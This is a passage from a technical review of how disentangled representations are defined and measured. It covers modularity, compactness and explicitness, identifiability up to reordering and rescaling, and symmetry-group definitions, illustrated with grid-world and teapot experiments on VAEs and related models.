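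Ridgeway and Mozer count modularity and explicitness as defining features of a disentangled representation, but not compactness. Their main example is the orientation θ of an object, from 0° to 360°. The obvious compact code is θ itself. Orientations of 1° and 359° look almost the same, but their codes differ by 358, whereas the codes for 1° and 3° differ by 2. The code (sin θ, cos θ) places orientations on a circle, where both pairs are the same distance apart, about 0.035, but it uses two latents for one factor.

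Any single latent for orientation must either jump somewhere or give two orientations the same value. If a latent varies continuously with orientation θ, so does the difference between its values at θ and θ + 180°. Increasing θ by 180° reverses the sign of this difference, so the difference must be zero at some orientation. The latent therefore has the same value at that orientation and the opposite one.

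Eastwood and Williams keep completeness as an ideal but accept that models with standard priors cannot reach it for circular factors. They trained four kinds of model, each with ten latents, on pictures of a teapot that varied in elevation, three colour values and azimuth, the camera's horizontal angle around the teapot. One model was InfoGAN, an image generator trained to make images that reveal some of its latents. Two of its latents resembled a sine and a cosine of the azimuth, and a third resembled a step function. Its completeness score was 0.59 for azimuth and at least 0.91 for each of the other four factors. The azimuth score is low partly because the sine and cosine take up two latents, although this is a sensible way to encode an angle. The circle code on the strip would have a completeness of only 0.37 for hue if its sine and cosine contributed equally to predicting hue.

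Compactness still has practical advantages. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a user could predict a factor from one variable and ignore the rest of the code, or set one variable to control the factor in a generated image. If a sine and a cosine encode orientation, changing only the cosine from 1 to 0 gives (0, 0), which encodes no orientation. But Almudévar and Ortega allow one "variable" to consist of several dimensions, so the sine and cosine together can satisfy their requirement. Definitions based on symmetry groups also assign a multi-dimensional subspace to a factor.

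Sepliarskaia and colleagues propose a compromise in which it must be possible to choose one latent per factor so that the chosen latents satisfy both readings and contain nearly all the information. The rectangle code passes because x and y are enough, and x² and y³ are redundant. The circle code still fails because the cosine alone cannot distinguish hue 1 from hue 3, and the sine alone cannot distinguish hue 0 from hue 2. The compromise therefore allows redundant latents, but it still rules out splitting a factor between latents, which Ridgeway and Mozer wanted to allow.

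### Whether recovery should be linear

Ridgeway and Mozer test explicitness with a linear classifier because neural networks usually process a code by taking weighted sums of its latents. They accept that the right test depends on what later stages do with the code. Their example of a four-valued factor encoded in one latent fails the linear test, but a classifier that fits a Gaussian distribution to each value could recover the factor. Carbonneau and colleagues consider a linear relation the simplest and arguably the most desirable. They think a person steering an image generator by hand only needs the factor to always rise or always fall as the latent increases.

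The choice of test can reverse a ranking. Eastwood and Williams predicted the teapot factors with a linear method, the lasso, and with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1, the errors were these:

| Model | Linear prediction | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.35 | 0.10 |
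| InfoGAN | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN's code was the easiest to read with a linear method, but a flexible method could extract more information from the two autoencoders' codes. Eastwood and Williams prefer the flexible method for measuring informativeness because a linear one also penalises codes for how they store information.

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) measures informativeness and explicitness separately. Informativeness is how well the best predictor in a chosen family can predict the factors from the code, and explicitness is how little capacity a predictor needs to do so. Explicitness is measured by training predictors of increasing capacity, such as deeper and deeper decision trees, and plotting their error against capacity. A code scores 1 if the weakest predictor already does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from a baseline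 to the best possible value as capacity grows. A raw image contains all the factors but needs a powerful predictor, whereas a noisy copy of the factors is easy to read but has noise that no predictor can remove. A linear mixture of the factors is perfectly informative and explicit but can still have a modularity of 0.

Factors are also easier to read from larger codes. On MPI3D-Real, an image data set with seven factors, Eastwood and colleagues enlarged an autoencoder's code from 10 latents to 500. Informativeness rose only from 0.99 to 1, but explicitness rose from 0.72 to 0.93.

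A linear test also depends on how the factor is recorded. On the strip, if hue is a number from 0 to 3, the plain code passes because its second latent is that number. The circle code fails because no linear rule gets all four hues right. For example, 1 − cos(πh/2) gives 0, 1 and 2 for the first three hues but 1 for hue 3. If hue is a category, the circle code passes, since a cut at a cosine of 0.5 separates hue 0 from the others and similar cuts work for the other hues. The plain code then fails because no single cut isolates hue 1. The same problem affects ordinary quantities, since a latent equal to a square's area is not a linear function of its side. Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested the code (s₁¹⁵, s₂¹⁵) for two factors s₁ and s₂ between −1 and 1. A score based on linear prediction gave it only 0.32 out of 1, although each latent is an invertible function of one factor.

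### Modularity against explicitness in the β-VAE

By measuring the criteria separately, Ridgeway and Mozer found a tradeoff in the β-VAE. They trained it on Sprites, a set of small colour pictures of 672 distinct video game characters. The characters vary in seven factors, including hair, armour and weapon, each with two to five values. As they raised β from 1, modularity improved but explicitness got worse.

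A likely explanation is that the β-VAE penalizes the code for carrying information about the image. Losing information makes factors harder to recover, but it need not lower the modularity score, which depends only on proportions. The position-only code on the strip is an extreme case, with perfect modularity but no information about hue.

The teapot experiment neither confirms nor refutes the trade-off. Eastwood and Williams compared only β = 1 and β = 6, and the two models had similar scores on all three criteria. The trade-off seems to come from the β-VAE rather than from a conflict between the criteria, since Ridgeway and Mozer's own method beat every version of the β-VAE on both modularity and explicitness. However, their method was given hints about which characters matched, and they acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair.

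### Recovery up to order and rescaling

The strictest version of "one factor per dimension" comes from identifiability theory, the study of when data and assumptions determine a model's hidden quantities. Nobody can expect to recover the original order of the factors or the units in which a graphics program stored them. The theory therefore permits a reordering and a separate invertible function for each coordinate, and nothing else. Eastwood and colleagues write this as

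zⱼ = hⱼ(s_π(j)) for every j,

where s₁, …, s_K are the factors, z₁, …, z_K are the latents, π is a reordering of the numbers 1 to K, and each hⱼ is an invertible function of one number. On the strip, the plain code meets this definition, as do (h, p) and (p³, 3 − h). The mixed code fails because its latents depend on both factors, and so does the code made of remainders that had misled the modularity score. The position-only code has too few latents and the circle code has too many.

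For continuous factors and smooth functions, the definition has an equivalent form in terms of the *Jacobian*, the matrix of partial derivatives of the latents with respect to the factors. Take z₁ = s₂³ + s₂ and z₂ = −2s₁. The Jacobian is

| | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 | 3s₂² + 1 |
| z₂ | −2 | 0 |

Each row and column of the Jacobian has exactly one non-zero entry, so reordering the rows can make it diagonal. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees produces a Jacobian with four non-zero entries, each about 0.71 or −0.71, at every point. The definition therefore excludes the rotated Gaussian code, which the statistical independence definition allowed. If the factors range freely over intervals, the non-zero entries stay in the same positions at every point. For them to change position, a smooth invertible code would have to pass through a point where the Jacobian did not have exactly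 one non-zero entry in each row and column.

In this version, modularity is the condition on the rows, compactness is the condition on the columns, and the invertible functions ensure that no information is lost. Linear recovery is not required. Eastwood and colleagues prove that perfect modularity, compactness and informativeness imply this form of recovery when there are as many latents as factors. Compactness is then redundant, because each factor needs its own latent and the numbers are equal. Their proof assumes a smooth, invertible predictor and a measure of importance that is zero only for latents the predictor does not use. Measures based on average performance can violate the second assumption, because a latent that improves some predictions and worsens others may have no effect on average. If the factors are also a linear function of the latents, and all variables have mean 0 and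 variance 1, only the order and signs of the latents remain undetermined. With informativeness and linear recovery but not modularity, the latents could be any invertible linear mixture of the factors.

The definition does not restrict how often factor values occur together. In a collection of fruit pictures, one latent for type and another for colour satisfy it even though the two latents are statistically dependent. They do not satisfy modularity based on mutual information, because the latent that depends only on type still carries information about colour. Kim and Mnih call their own definition "simplistic" because it does not allow correlated or hierarchical factors.

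By 2026, recovery up to order and rescaling had become a standard target for proofs. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) proves it by first showing that each row of the Jacobian has at most one non-zero entry. Because the map is invertible, no row can be all zeros and no two rows can have their non-zero entry in the same column. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves the same kind of recovery from the pattern of which observed variables depend on which latents.

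*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) shows that any alternative explanation of the same data must differ from the true one by a map whose Jacobian is the product of a diagonal matrix, an orthogonal matrix (such as a rotation) and another diagonal matrix. The independence of the latents then reduces the orthogonal matrix to a permutation, but this step fails for standard Gaussian latents. *DSReg* (2026) addresses that case by using information from outside the latents' distribution. It uses a dependency structure that a rotation would alter, and recovers the latents up to order and sign. To explain why recovery up to a linear map is not enough, it gives the example of a code that mixes an object's position with the lighting. This code predicts the scene as well as a separated one would, but a controller that can change only one latent cannot move the object without changing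 the lighting.

Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, define disentanglement as this form of recovery and apply it to the parameters of physical systems, such as masses and spring constants. They rely on each parameter usually affecting only part of a system. Suppose two parameters each affect a different quantity. A model whose latents are half their sum and half their difference needs both latents to predict either quantity, so it has four dependences where the true system has two. They prove that a model with no more dependences than the true system recovers every parameter if no parameter affects everything that another affects and some further conditions hold.

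They tested the idea on four simulated systems. In one, two particles move against resistance and a spring pulls one of them towards a fixed point. All the networks predicted the motion about equally well. Those trained to use few dependences recovered the parameters almost perfectly, but an ordinary network mixed them. In the successful model, raising one latent weakened the spring, and the other two latents controlled the horizontal and vertical resistance.

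## Disentanglement defined by symmetry groups

Applying the rule of one factor per dimension requires a list of factors. Higgins and colleagues start instead from the changes that can happen in a world, such as an object moving or changing colour, and look at how each change affects the code. They present the result as the first formal definition of a disentangled representation.

Their example is a grid world with one object. The object can step left, right, up or down, or move one step around a circle of hues. If it steps off one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge. With N columns, N rows and N hues, the world has N³ states, each a triple (x, y, c).

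### Groups, actions and direct products

A *symmetry* is a reversible transformation that leaves some property of a thing unchanged. Every move and hue change in the grid world is a symmetry, because the object stays the same object. A set of transformations is a *group* under these conditions:

- Doing one transformation and then another always gives a transformation in the set.
- Composition is associative, so (rs)t = r(st).
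- The set includes the identity, which changes nothing.
- Every transformation has an inverse in the set that undoes it.

The horizontal shifts of the grid world form the *cyclic group* C_N, which has N elements because N steps to the right bring the object back to where it began. The vertical shifts and the hue changes also form cyclic groups with N elements, but they change the object in different ways.

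A group is distinct from its *action*, the rule for what each element of the group does to the members of some set. The identity leaves every member unchanged, and applying two elements in turn has the same effect as applying their composite. In *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022) give the example of the eight rotations and reflections of a square, which can act on a picture of a cat or a teapot at any resolution. In the definition of disentanglement, the same group acts on both the states of the world and the codes.

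Any transformation of the grid world can be written as a triple (a, b, d), which is a shift by a columns, b rows and d hues. Composing two transformations adds their column, row and hue shifts separately. A group with this structure is a *direct product* of smaller groups, here G = G_x × G_y × G_c. In a direct product, elements of different subgroups commute, meaning they can be applied in either order with the same result.

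Elements of the same subgroup need not commute. In another example from the 2022 review, three tables each hold a cube and a pyramid. The order of two swaps of cubes can matter, but any reordering of the cubes commutes with any reordering of the pyramids, so the whole group is a direct product. Each of the eight symmetries of a square is a unique combination of rotations and left-right flips, but the group is not a direct product of the two because their order can matter. If a mark starts in the top right corner, an anticlockwise quarter turn followed by a flip returns it there, but a flip followed by the same turn puts it in the bottom left.

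### The three conditions

As before, m(x, y, c) = f(g(x, y, c)) is the composed map from a state to its code. (Higgins and colleagues write f for the composed map.) Let w be a state, t a transformation in G, and t·w the state that results when t acts on w. A code is disentangled with respect to a decomposition G = G₁ × … × Gₙ under three conditions:

1. The group G acts on the set of codes, Z.
2. The map m is *equivariant*: m(t·w) = t·m(w) for every t and w. Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same code as encoding it first and then transforming the code.
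3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that only G₁ affects Z₁, only G₂ affects Z₂, and so on. If Z is a vector space, the parts are subspaces.

Each part is thus invariant to every subgroup but one, while the code as a whole can keep the information about all of them.

The first two conditions are easy to meet. If m gives every state a different code, we can define the transformation of a code by finding its state, transforming that state and encoding the result. If m gives several states the same code, the conditions may fail. Suppose the only latent is x/2, rounded down, so that columns 0 and 1 both have code 0. A step right takes column 0 to column 1, whose code is still 0, but takes column 1 to column 2, whose code is 1. No rule based only on the code 0 can produce both results.

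Different states can also produce the same image, for example when one object hides another. If each state produces a different image, transformations of states correspond to transformations of images. Tonnaer uses this correspondence to restate the definition for the encoder alone, because an encoder that is equivariant on images makes m equivariant on states.

The third condition is therefore the main restriction, and the split has to be into subspaces. If any relabelling of the codes counted as a split, every code that distinguishes all the states would qualify as disentangled.

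### The linear version

The basic definition does not restrict how a subgroup transforms its own subspace. In the *linear* version, every transformation must act on the code as multiplication by a matrix, and the matrix for a composite transformation must be the product of the matrices for its parts. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group, a different sense of the word from that in "representation learning".

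Higgins and colleagues give a code for the grid world that meets the linear version:

m(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

The complex number e^(iθ) = cos θ + i sin θ is the point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1. Each complex number takes two real latents, so the code has six. One step right, one step up and one step in hue act on a code (z₁, z₂, z₃) as follows:

- Right: (e^(2πi/N) z₁, z₂, z₃)
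- Up: (z₁, e^(2πi/N) z₂, z₃)
- Hue: (z₁, z₂, e^(2πi/N) z₃)

Equivariance holds for a step right because multiplying the first entry of the code by e^(2πi/N) gives e^(2πi(x+1)/N), the entry for the next column. In the last column, x = N − 1, the product is e^(2πi) = 1, the entry for column 0, so the wrap-around needs no special rule. The same calculation works for rows and hues, and the result extends to longer shifts because they are repeated steps.

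In real numbers, a step right rotates the first two latents, u and v, by the angle α = 2π/N:

(u, v) → (u cos α − v sin α, u sin α + v cos α).

A step right rotates the first two latents and leaves the other four unchanged. For N = 8, the angle of rotation is 45 degrees. The state (7, 2, 5) has the code (0.71, −0.71, 0, 1, −0.71, −0.71), and a step right changes the code to (1, 0, 0, 1, −0.71, −0.71), which is the code for (0, 2, 5). The matrix for any transformation consists of three 2 × 2 rotation blocks along the diagonal, one for each subgroup, so the third condition holds as well.

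A code can be linear and equivariant without being disentangled. For example, if we ignore hue and let N = 5, the code (e^(2πi(x+y)/5), e^(2πi(x−y)/5)) gives each of the 25 positions a different value. A step right rotates both planes by 72 degrees, and a step up rotates the first by 72 degrees and the second by −72. No change of axes can disentangle this code, because these are the only two planes that every shift maps onto themselves, and both subgroups rotate both planes.

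Higgins and colleagues define the linear version in terms of such blocks. A block is *irreducible* if it contains no smaller nonzero subspace that every transformation maps into itself. A linear code is disentangled when each of its irreducible blocks is changed by at most one of the subgroups. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) extends the definition by connecting it to the isotypic decomposition, which groups all irreducible blocks of the same type into one subspace.

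The linear version needs two real latents for each cyclic factor with more than two values. On a single latent, a linear map can only multiply by a number k. Since N steps must return every code to its starting value, k must be 1 or −1 unless all the codes are zero. If k is 1, every position has the same code, and if k is −1, the code alternates between two values. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, concluded that a grid without colour needs four latents instead of two. Their proof overlooks k = −1, but that case cannot separate more than two positions, so the conclusion holds for larger grids.

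### Which codes pass

The strip from the earlier examples does not quite fit the definition, because an object at position 7 cannot step right. Joining the ends of the strip, so that position 7 is next to position 0, turns its symmetries into the direct product C₈ × C₄. The codes then compare as follows:

| Code | Latents | Disentangled | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | p, h | Yes | No |
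| Mixed | p + h, p − h | Yes | No |
| Circle | p, cos(πh/2), sin(πh/2) | Yes | No |
| Two circles | cos(πp/4), sin(πp/4), cos(πh/2), sin(πh/2) | Yes | Yes |
| Remainders | p + 2h (mod 8), p + h (mod 4) | No | No |
| Position-only | p | Depends on the reading | No |

The plain code passes because a transformation may include a nonlinear jump, such as from 7 back to 0. The circle code passes because a subspace may have any number of dimensions, so the definition does not require compactness. The code of remainders fails even though its latents are statistically independent, because no direction in its plane responds to only one subgroup.

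The mixed code equals p(1, 1) + h(1, −1), so position moves it along one diagonal and hue moves it along the other. Higgins and colleagues state explicitly that the subspaces need not line up with the latents, so the two diagonals are, surprisingly, a valid split. They also say their definition agrees with modularity, but this is true only of the subspaces, not of the mixed code's individual latents.

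The definition also doesn't fix the axes within a subspace, so Higgins and colleagues accept rotated position axes when all changes of position count as one subgroup. A colour subspace could use one dimension for hue or several for the amounts of red, green and blue.

As the position-only code shows, the definition lets only hue changes affect the second part but doesn't make clear whether they must. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues think they need not, and prove that a code with the same value for every state is disentangled with respect to every decomposition. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, require each subgroup to change its own subspace, which excludes both the constant code and the position-only code. Their wording is closer to the original aim, since Higgins and colleagues also want the code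 to capture every factor in the chosen decomposition.

### What a trained network learned

Higgins and colleagues trained CCI-VAE, a variant of the β-VAE, on pictures of the grid world, with shades of grey as the colours. The model learned a code close to (λ₁x, λ₂y, λ₃c), where the λs are constants. Each subgroup moved the code along its own axis, and a step right followed by a step up changed the code by roughly the sum of the changes from each step alone. They considered this an acceptable approximation to a disentangled code.

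The code differs from the three circles in two ways. First, a step right adds λ₁ to the first latent, which is not a linear map because a linear map leaves zero at zero. Second, the code is not cyclic. After N steps right the object is back where it started, but adding λ₁ N times does not return the latent to its starting value, and the first and last columns have codes at opposite ends of the axis.

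A jump in the action can fix the second fault without changing the code. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a version of CCI-VAE on a wrap-around grid without colour, then trained a second network to predict how each step changes the two latents. The second network learned the wrap-around, so the code and action together came close to meeting the basic definition.

Giving CCI-VAE more latents did not produce the circles; it used only two of the four available. Separate pictures do not show that the last column is next to the first, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that the same set of pictures can come from worlds in which the symmetries act differently. For example, repeated hue steps might run through red, green and blue in one world and red, blue and green in another.

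Caselles-Dupré and colleagues therefore trained their own network, Forward-VAE, on transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. The network learns one matrix per action to predict the next image's code, and its training objective includes the squared error of this prediction. The mean squared difference between the learned matrices and the ideal rotations was about 10⁻⁴. However, the researchers had built in the split by letting each matrix change only two of the four latents. Without this restriction, the action was still linear, but single latents no longer controlled only x or only y. They called this code entangled, although mixing x and y within single latents does not rule out a split along other axes.

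Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, looked for rotations in six standard autoencoders trained on the same kind of grid, allowing for tilted axes. For each action, they fitted a rotation and a change of axes, then measured how well these predicted the next code. The average errors were between 16% and 61% of the typical distance between codes, compared with 5% for Forward-VAE. Linear disentangled codes do not seem to appear by default, at least in this small world.

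Quessard and colleagues found evidence that CCI-VAE's flat grid comes from the overlap in pixels between neighbouring positions. On pictures of a wrap-around grid, CCI-VAE again arranged the codes in a flat grid, while their own method, which uses transitions, recovered the two circles. They then removed the overlap by replacing each picture with a list of zeros and a single 1 marking the object's cell. CCI-VAE found no structure in these lists, but the method based on transitions still found the circles.

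Linearity is well defined mathematically, but its benefits are less clear. Higgins and colleagues expected a linear code to make it easier for an agent to learn the effects of its actions, but they did not require it. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested several codes by training a random forest to predict which action had occurred between two states. The linear code did best when they restricted the size of the trees, and the non-linear disentangled code did best when training examples were scarce. With enough data and large enough trees, every code reached 100% accuracy, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues described the advantage as not very substantial.

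Scores based on other definitions give conflicting results for the linear code. Painter and colleagues found that Forward-VAE scored 0.96 on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, while no standard autoencoder exceeded 0.22. But Forward-VAE had the lowest mutual information gap, at 0.02. This gap is the difference between the two latents that carry the most information about a factor. The linear code represents a circle with a sine and a cosine, which are about equally informative, so the gap is small even when the representation is correct.

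### Rotations in space

The definition also rules out some separations that seem natural, such as giving each of the three perpendicular axes about which an object can turn its own latent. The group of all rotations in space, SO(3), is not a direct product of rotations about the three axes, because these rotations do not commute. For example, a quarter turn about x followed by a quarter turn about y leaves an arrow that started along the z axis pointing along −y, but the same turns in the opposite order leave it pointing along x.

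Suppose one part of a code responded only to turns about the x-axis and another only to turns about the y-axis. Each part would change in the same way whichever turn came first, so both orders would produce the same code. But the two orders leave the object in different orientations, so the same code would represent two different orientations.

Quessard and colleagues point out that SO(3) has no non-trivial decomposition into a direct product. The rotations therefore belong in one block. They can still be separate from colour, because rotating an object and recolouring it commute. The group for both is SO(3) × G_c.

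Quessard and colleagues tested this with pictures of a teapot. Six actions rotated the scene by 72 degrees in either direction about one of three axes, and two moved the background forwards or backwards through five colours. Their network learned a matrix for each action from a sequence of 1,000 random actions, without being told which ones were rotations. They built the matrices from rotations in pairs of latents and penalised the use of more than one pair per action. With five latents, the network used three for the rotations and the other two for colour. The penalty is stricter than the definition because it favours blocks that line up with the latents.

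### Why transformations instead of factors

Higgins and colleagues called the older idea of "data generative factors" ill-defined. A graphics program may have a separate parameter for each angle of rotation even if the angles cannot have separate codes. The symmetry group determines whether they can, and whether a linear code needs several dimensions for a factor.

They took their inspiration from physics. Noether's theorem, proved in the 1910s, links each continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity. Symmetry under shifts in space corresponds to conservation of momentum, and symmetry under shifts in time corresponds to conservation of energy. Physicists went on to study transformations to discover and classify objects. The analogy is a reason to try the approach, but ordinary scenes have less perfect symmetries. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that a second object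 on the grid would break the symmetry whenever the first came close to it, and that an irreversible action, such as eating an item, does not belong to any symmetry group.

The closest precursors were two papers on learning from transformed images. Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*, argued that coordinates mixed by a symmetry are not separate parts. Rotating a picture can change every pixel while the object stays the same, so single pixels are poor candidates for the object's parts. A change of axes may reveal subspaces that no rotation mixes. They took the irreducible subspaces as the elementary parts, following a principle physicists use to identify elementary particles. For the commutative groups they studied, each part is a plane in which the transformation acts as a 2 × 2 rotation, like the blocks in the grid world code.

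Their next paper, *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (Cohen and Welling, 2014), extended the idea to rotations in space. Turning an object brings hidden surfaces into view, so the rotation cannot act on the image alone. They gave each object one latent vector, rotated that vector for each view, and used a neural network to produce the image. The rotations acted in blocks of 1, 3, 5 and up to 19 latents, and mixed only latents in the same block. The network produced reasonable images of known objects at angles missing from its training data.

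The same paper connects symmetry with the statistical approach. Cohen and Welling proved that if every transformation in a suitable group is equally likely, the latents of an irreducible code are uncorrelated. For example, the sine and cosine in the circle code are uncorrelated, though not independent. In real data, transformations are rarely equally likely. Photographs, for instance, show more upright faces than upside-down ones. Cohen and Welling therefore regarded decorrelation and independence as "surrogate objectives" for a deeper structural goal.

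*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) describes the change as replacing a product of distributions with a product of groups. The three conditions do not depend on how often any state occurs, so making some hues rare, or more common in some columns, would not affect whether a code passes. The result does depend on how the group is divided into subgroups, and Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful division is already known.

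## What the symmetry definition leaves undecided

Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement relative to a decomposition of the symmetry group chosen in advance. Even the small group of the grid world has many decompositions, and a representation that is entangled under one can be disentangled under another.

### Several ways to divide one group

Take the grid world with eight columns and eight hues, and ignore the rows. Each transformation is a pair (a, d), a shift by a columns and a change of d hues. The obvious subgroups are the shifts alone, (a, 0), and the hue changes alone, (0, d). But the joint changes (a, a), which shift the object and change its hue by the same number of steps, also form a subgroup. Every transformation combines one joint change with one hue change in exactly one way:

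(a, d) = (a, a) + (0, d − a),

where all numbers wrap around at 8. The order of the two changes makes no difference, so the group is also the direct product of the joint changes and the hue changes. The code (x, c − x), with the difference again wrapping around at 8, fits this second decomposition:

| Change | New state | Code (x, c) | Code (x, c − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x = 5, c = 2 | (5, 2) | (5, 5) |
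| One step right | x = 6, c = 2 | (6, 2) | (6, 4) |
| One step in hue | x = 5, c = 3 | (5, 3) | (5, 6) |
| Both at once | x = 6, c = 3 | (6, 3) | (6, 5) |

In the second code, a joint step changes only the first latent and a hue step changes only the second. This code therefore satisfies the definition, as (x, c) does, but for a different decomposition. Tilting the axes does not make (x, c) satisfy the definition for joint changes too, because a joint step usually moves (x, c) by (1, 1) but moves it by (1, −7) when the hue wraps from 7 to 0, and no single axis contains both directions. The linear version of the definition also accepts both codes, since x and c − x can each have their own circle. With five columns and five hues, the group has six subgroups of five elements. Any two of them form a decomposition, so there are 15 decompositions, only one of which separates position from hue.

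Higgins and colleagues anticipated this. They call a decomposition that keeps position and colour mixed "possible, but not natural", and assume that the structure of the world determines the natural one. They expect an agent to discover it by acting and watching what stays the same. Gravity, for instance, could help it tell vertical movements from horizontal ones. This reply depends on which actions the agent can take. If one lever moved and recoloured the object together and another only recoloured it, experimenting with them would lead the agent towards the mixed decomposition.

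A decomposition can also be coarser or finer. Higgins and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some tasks need only a single subspace for position and others need separate ones for columns and rows. In discussing finer decompositions, they wrongly state that a cyclic group may decompose whenever its order is not prime, and give C₄ as an example. In C₄, a single step right must be repeated four times to return the object to its starting column, whereas in C₂ × C₂ two repetitions of any element are enough, so the two groups are different. A cyclic group decomposes only if at least two different primes divide its order.

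On a grid with six columns, the group of cyclic horizontal shifts, C₆, splits into C₂ × C₃. The column number x is determined by its remainders when divided by 2 and by 3. A shift of three columns changes only the first remainder, and a shift of two changes only the second. Both remainders are needed to recover the column, although Higgins and colleagues expected the extra subspaces from such a split to be redundant. With seven columns there is no such split, so the number of separable parts in "horizontal position" depends on the width of the grid.

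### What still images leave out

Choosing a decomposition of the group does not determine how the group acts. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that worlds in which the group acts differently can produce the same pictures. Their formula overcounts these worlds in their own example of three colours. It gives five alternatives to the original world, but a cycle through three colours can run in only two orders, so there is just one alternative, which merely swaps forwards and backwards.

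An unordered set of pictures in four hues is consistent with more than one cycle of those hues. Red is next to yellow and blue in the cycle red, yellow, green, blue, but next to green and blue in the cycle red, green, yellow, blue.

How much this matters depends on the version of the definition. For the basic version, any code that distinguishes all the states works in both worlds, and the pictures omit only the rule for changing the code. For the linear version, the code itself must change. Suppose an encoder places red, yellow, green and blue at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle, but the world steps from red to green to yellow to blue. Green is opposite red on the circle, so a matrix that takes red to green must also take green back to red. But the world goes from green to yellow next, so no matrix can produce both steps.

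Caselles-Dupré and colleagues concluded that learning requires transitions. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, accepted this but found that a limited number of labelled transitions is enough. To measure success, they take images produced from one base image by known transformations, undo each transformation by applying the inverse matrix to the image's code, and calculate the average squared distance of the results from their mean. For a perfect code, the results coincide and the distance is 0. For the four hues in the wrong order, undoing 90 degrees per step leaves points at 0, 90, −90 and 0 degrees, so the average is 0.75.

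Tonnaer and colleagues then added this quantity to the training objective of a variational autoencoder, for pairs of images with a known transformation between them. They tested the method on three sets of images, each with two cyclic factors of 64 steps. Training on a few labelled pairs, or on 50 random walks of 100 steps, gave good results, whereas β-VAE, FactorVAE and the other standard methods did poorly on the new measure. They could not get reasonable results from Forward-VAE on these images, although they reproduced its success on the original grid. Their method requires the designer to know the group, its decomposition and suitable matrices in advance.

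Other assumptions might replace the transitions. *Towards Building A Group-based Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement Framework* (2021) proves that three conditions (on the model, the group structure and the data) are together sufficient to meet the definition without supervision. Its guiding example treats the flips and rotations of a regular polygon as separate factors, although they do not form a direct product, just as those of the square do not.

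### Shapes that look the same after a turn

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, found a problem that more data cannot solve. They require one subspace to contain all and only the information about a transformation, and another to contain everything else about the image. Their simplest case is an image of three pixels that shift in a cycle. Most such images take three different forms as they shift, so the first subspace needs three points, which must be the same for every image. A completely black image has only one form, so an encoder can give it only one point, not the required three.

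Images close to a symmetric one also cause problems. An equilateral triangle with a tiny nick in one corner looks almost the same after a turn of 120 degrees, but its code should have moved a third of the way around a circle. The encoder must therefore be discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change to the image can cause a large jump in the code. Neural networks usually compute continuous functions, and Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that no continuous encoder can achieve their separation for any finite group acting on the space of all images.

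Their experiments fit the theory. When they trained three kinds of variational autoencoder on handwritten 4s in ten orientations, a single latent roughly controlled rotation. With all ten digits, turning an image changed many latents, and the changes did not stay within any small subspace. They then gave a network the angle of each turn and allowed the turn to affect only two latents. This worked for only some digits. On a set of 2,000 simple shapes, the network often replaced the shape with a different, stereotyped one. They accept that a larger network with more examples might learn to separate shape from pose in practice, though not perfectly for every shape.

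The proof depends on the word "only", which is not in the definition of Higgins and colleagues. Let the three pixels have values a, b and c, and let ω = e^(2πi/3). An encoder can return the average of the pixels and the complex number

a + bω + cω².

A cyclic shift leaves the average unchanged and rotates the complex number by 120 degrees. This encoder is continuous and loses no information. It also handles the black image, which shifts leave unchanged, because its complex code is 0 and rotation leaves 0 unchanged. The complex number also contains information about which image is shifting. Bouchacourt and colleagues forbid this, but Higgins and colleagues allow it if the shifts are the only symmetries. The objection applies again if changes of shape count as another subgroup, because the subspace for pose must then ignore shape. An L-shape needs different pose codes before and after a 120-degree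 turn, but an equilateral triangle looks the same after the turn and so must keep the same code.

Bouchacourt and colleagues respond by dropping the subspaces. Their definition gives each subgroup a *distributed operator*, which may change the entire code, and still requires the encoder to be equivariant. For a cyclic group of K steps, they divide the code into blocks of K latents and move every entry in a block along by one place. With this operator, even a linear encoder learned to rotate simple shapes, but it failed when rotation could affect only two latents. The subgroups need not commute, so the definition also covers combinations of rotations and shifts. A model with several operators handled four rotations combined with five horizontal and five vertical shifts.

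The new definition gives up much of the original aim. An encoder that returns the pixels unchanged satisfies it, because shifting an image is already an operation on the whole code. A user with the right operators can still change one factor at a time, but may no longer be able to read a factor from a few latents. Bouchacourt and colleagues expect a useful encoder to rearrange information so that simple operators can act on it, but their definition does not require this.

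Training can also go wrong when a continuous encoder exists. An L-shaped block looks different at every angle, so its rotations can correspond exactly to points on a circle. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023), networks trained on such blocks sometimes learned a path that crosses itself like a figure eight, which produces jumps when the network projects the path onto the circle. In *Topological degree as a discrete diagnostic for disentanglement*, Ravelonanosy, Menkovski and Portegies propose checking codes that lie on a sphere by calculating the encoder's topological degree, the number of times it wraps the data around the sphere, counting direction.

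### Changes that nobody can undo

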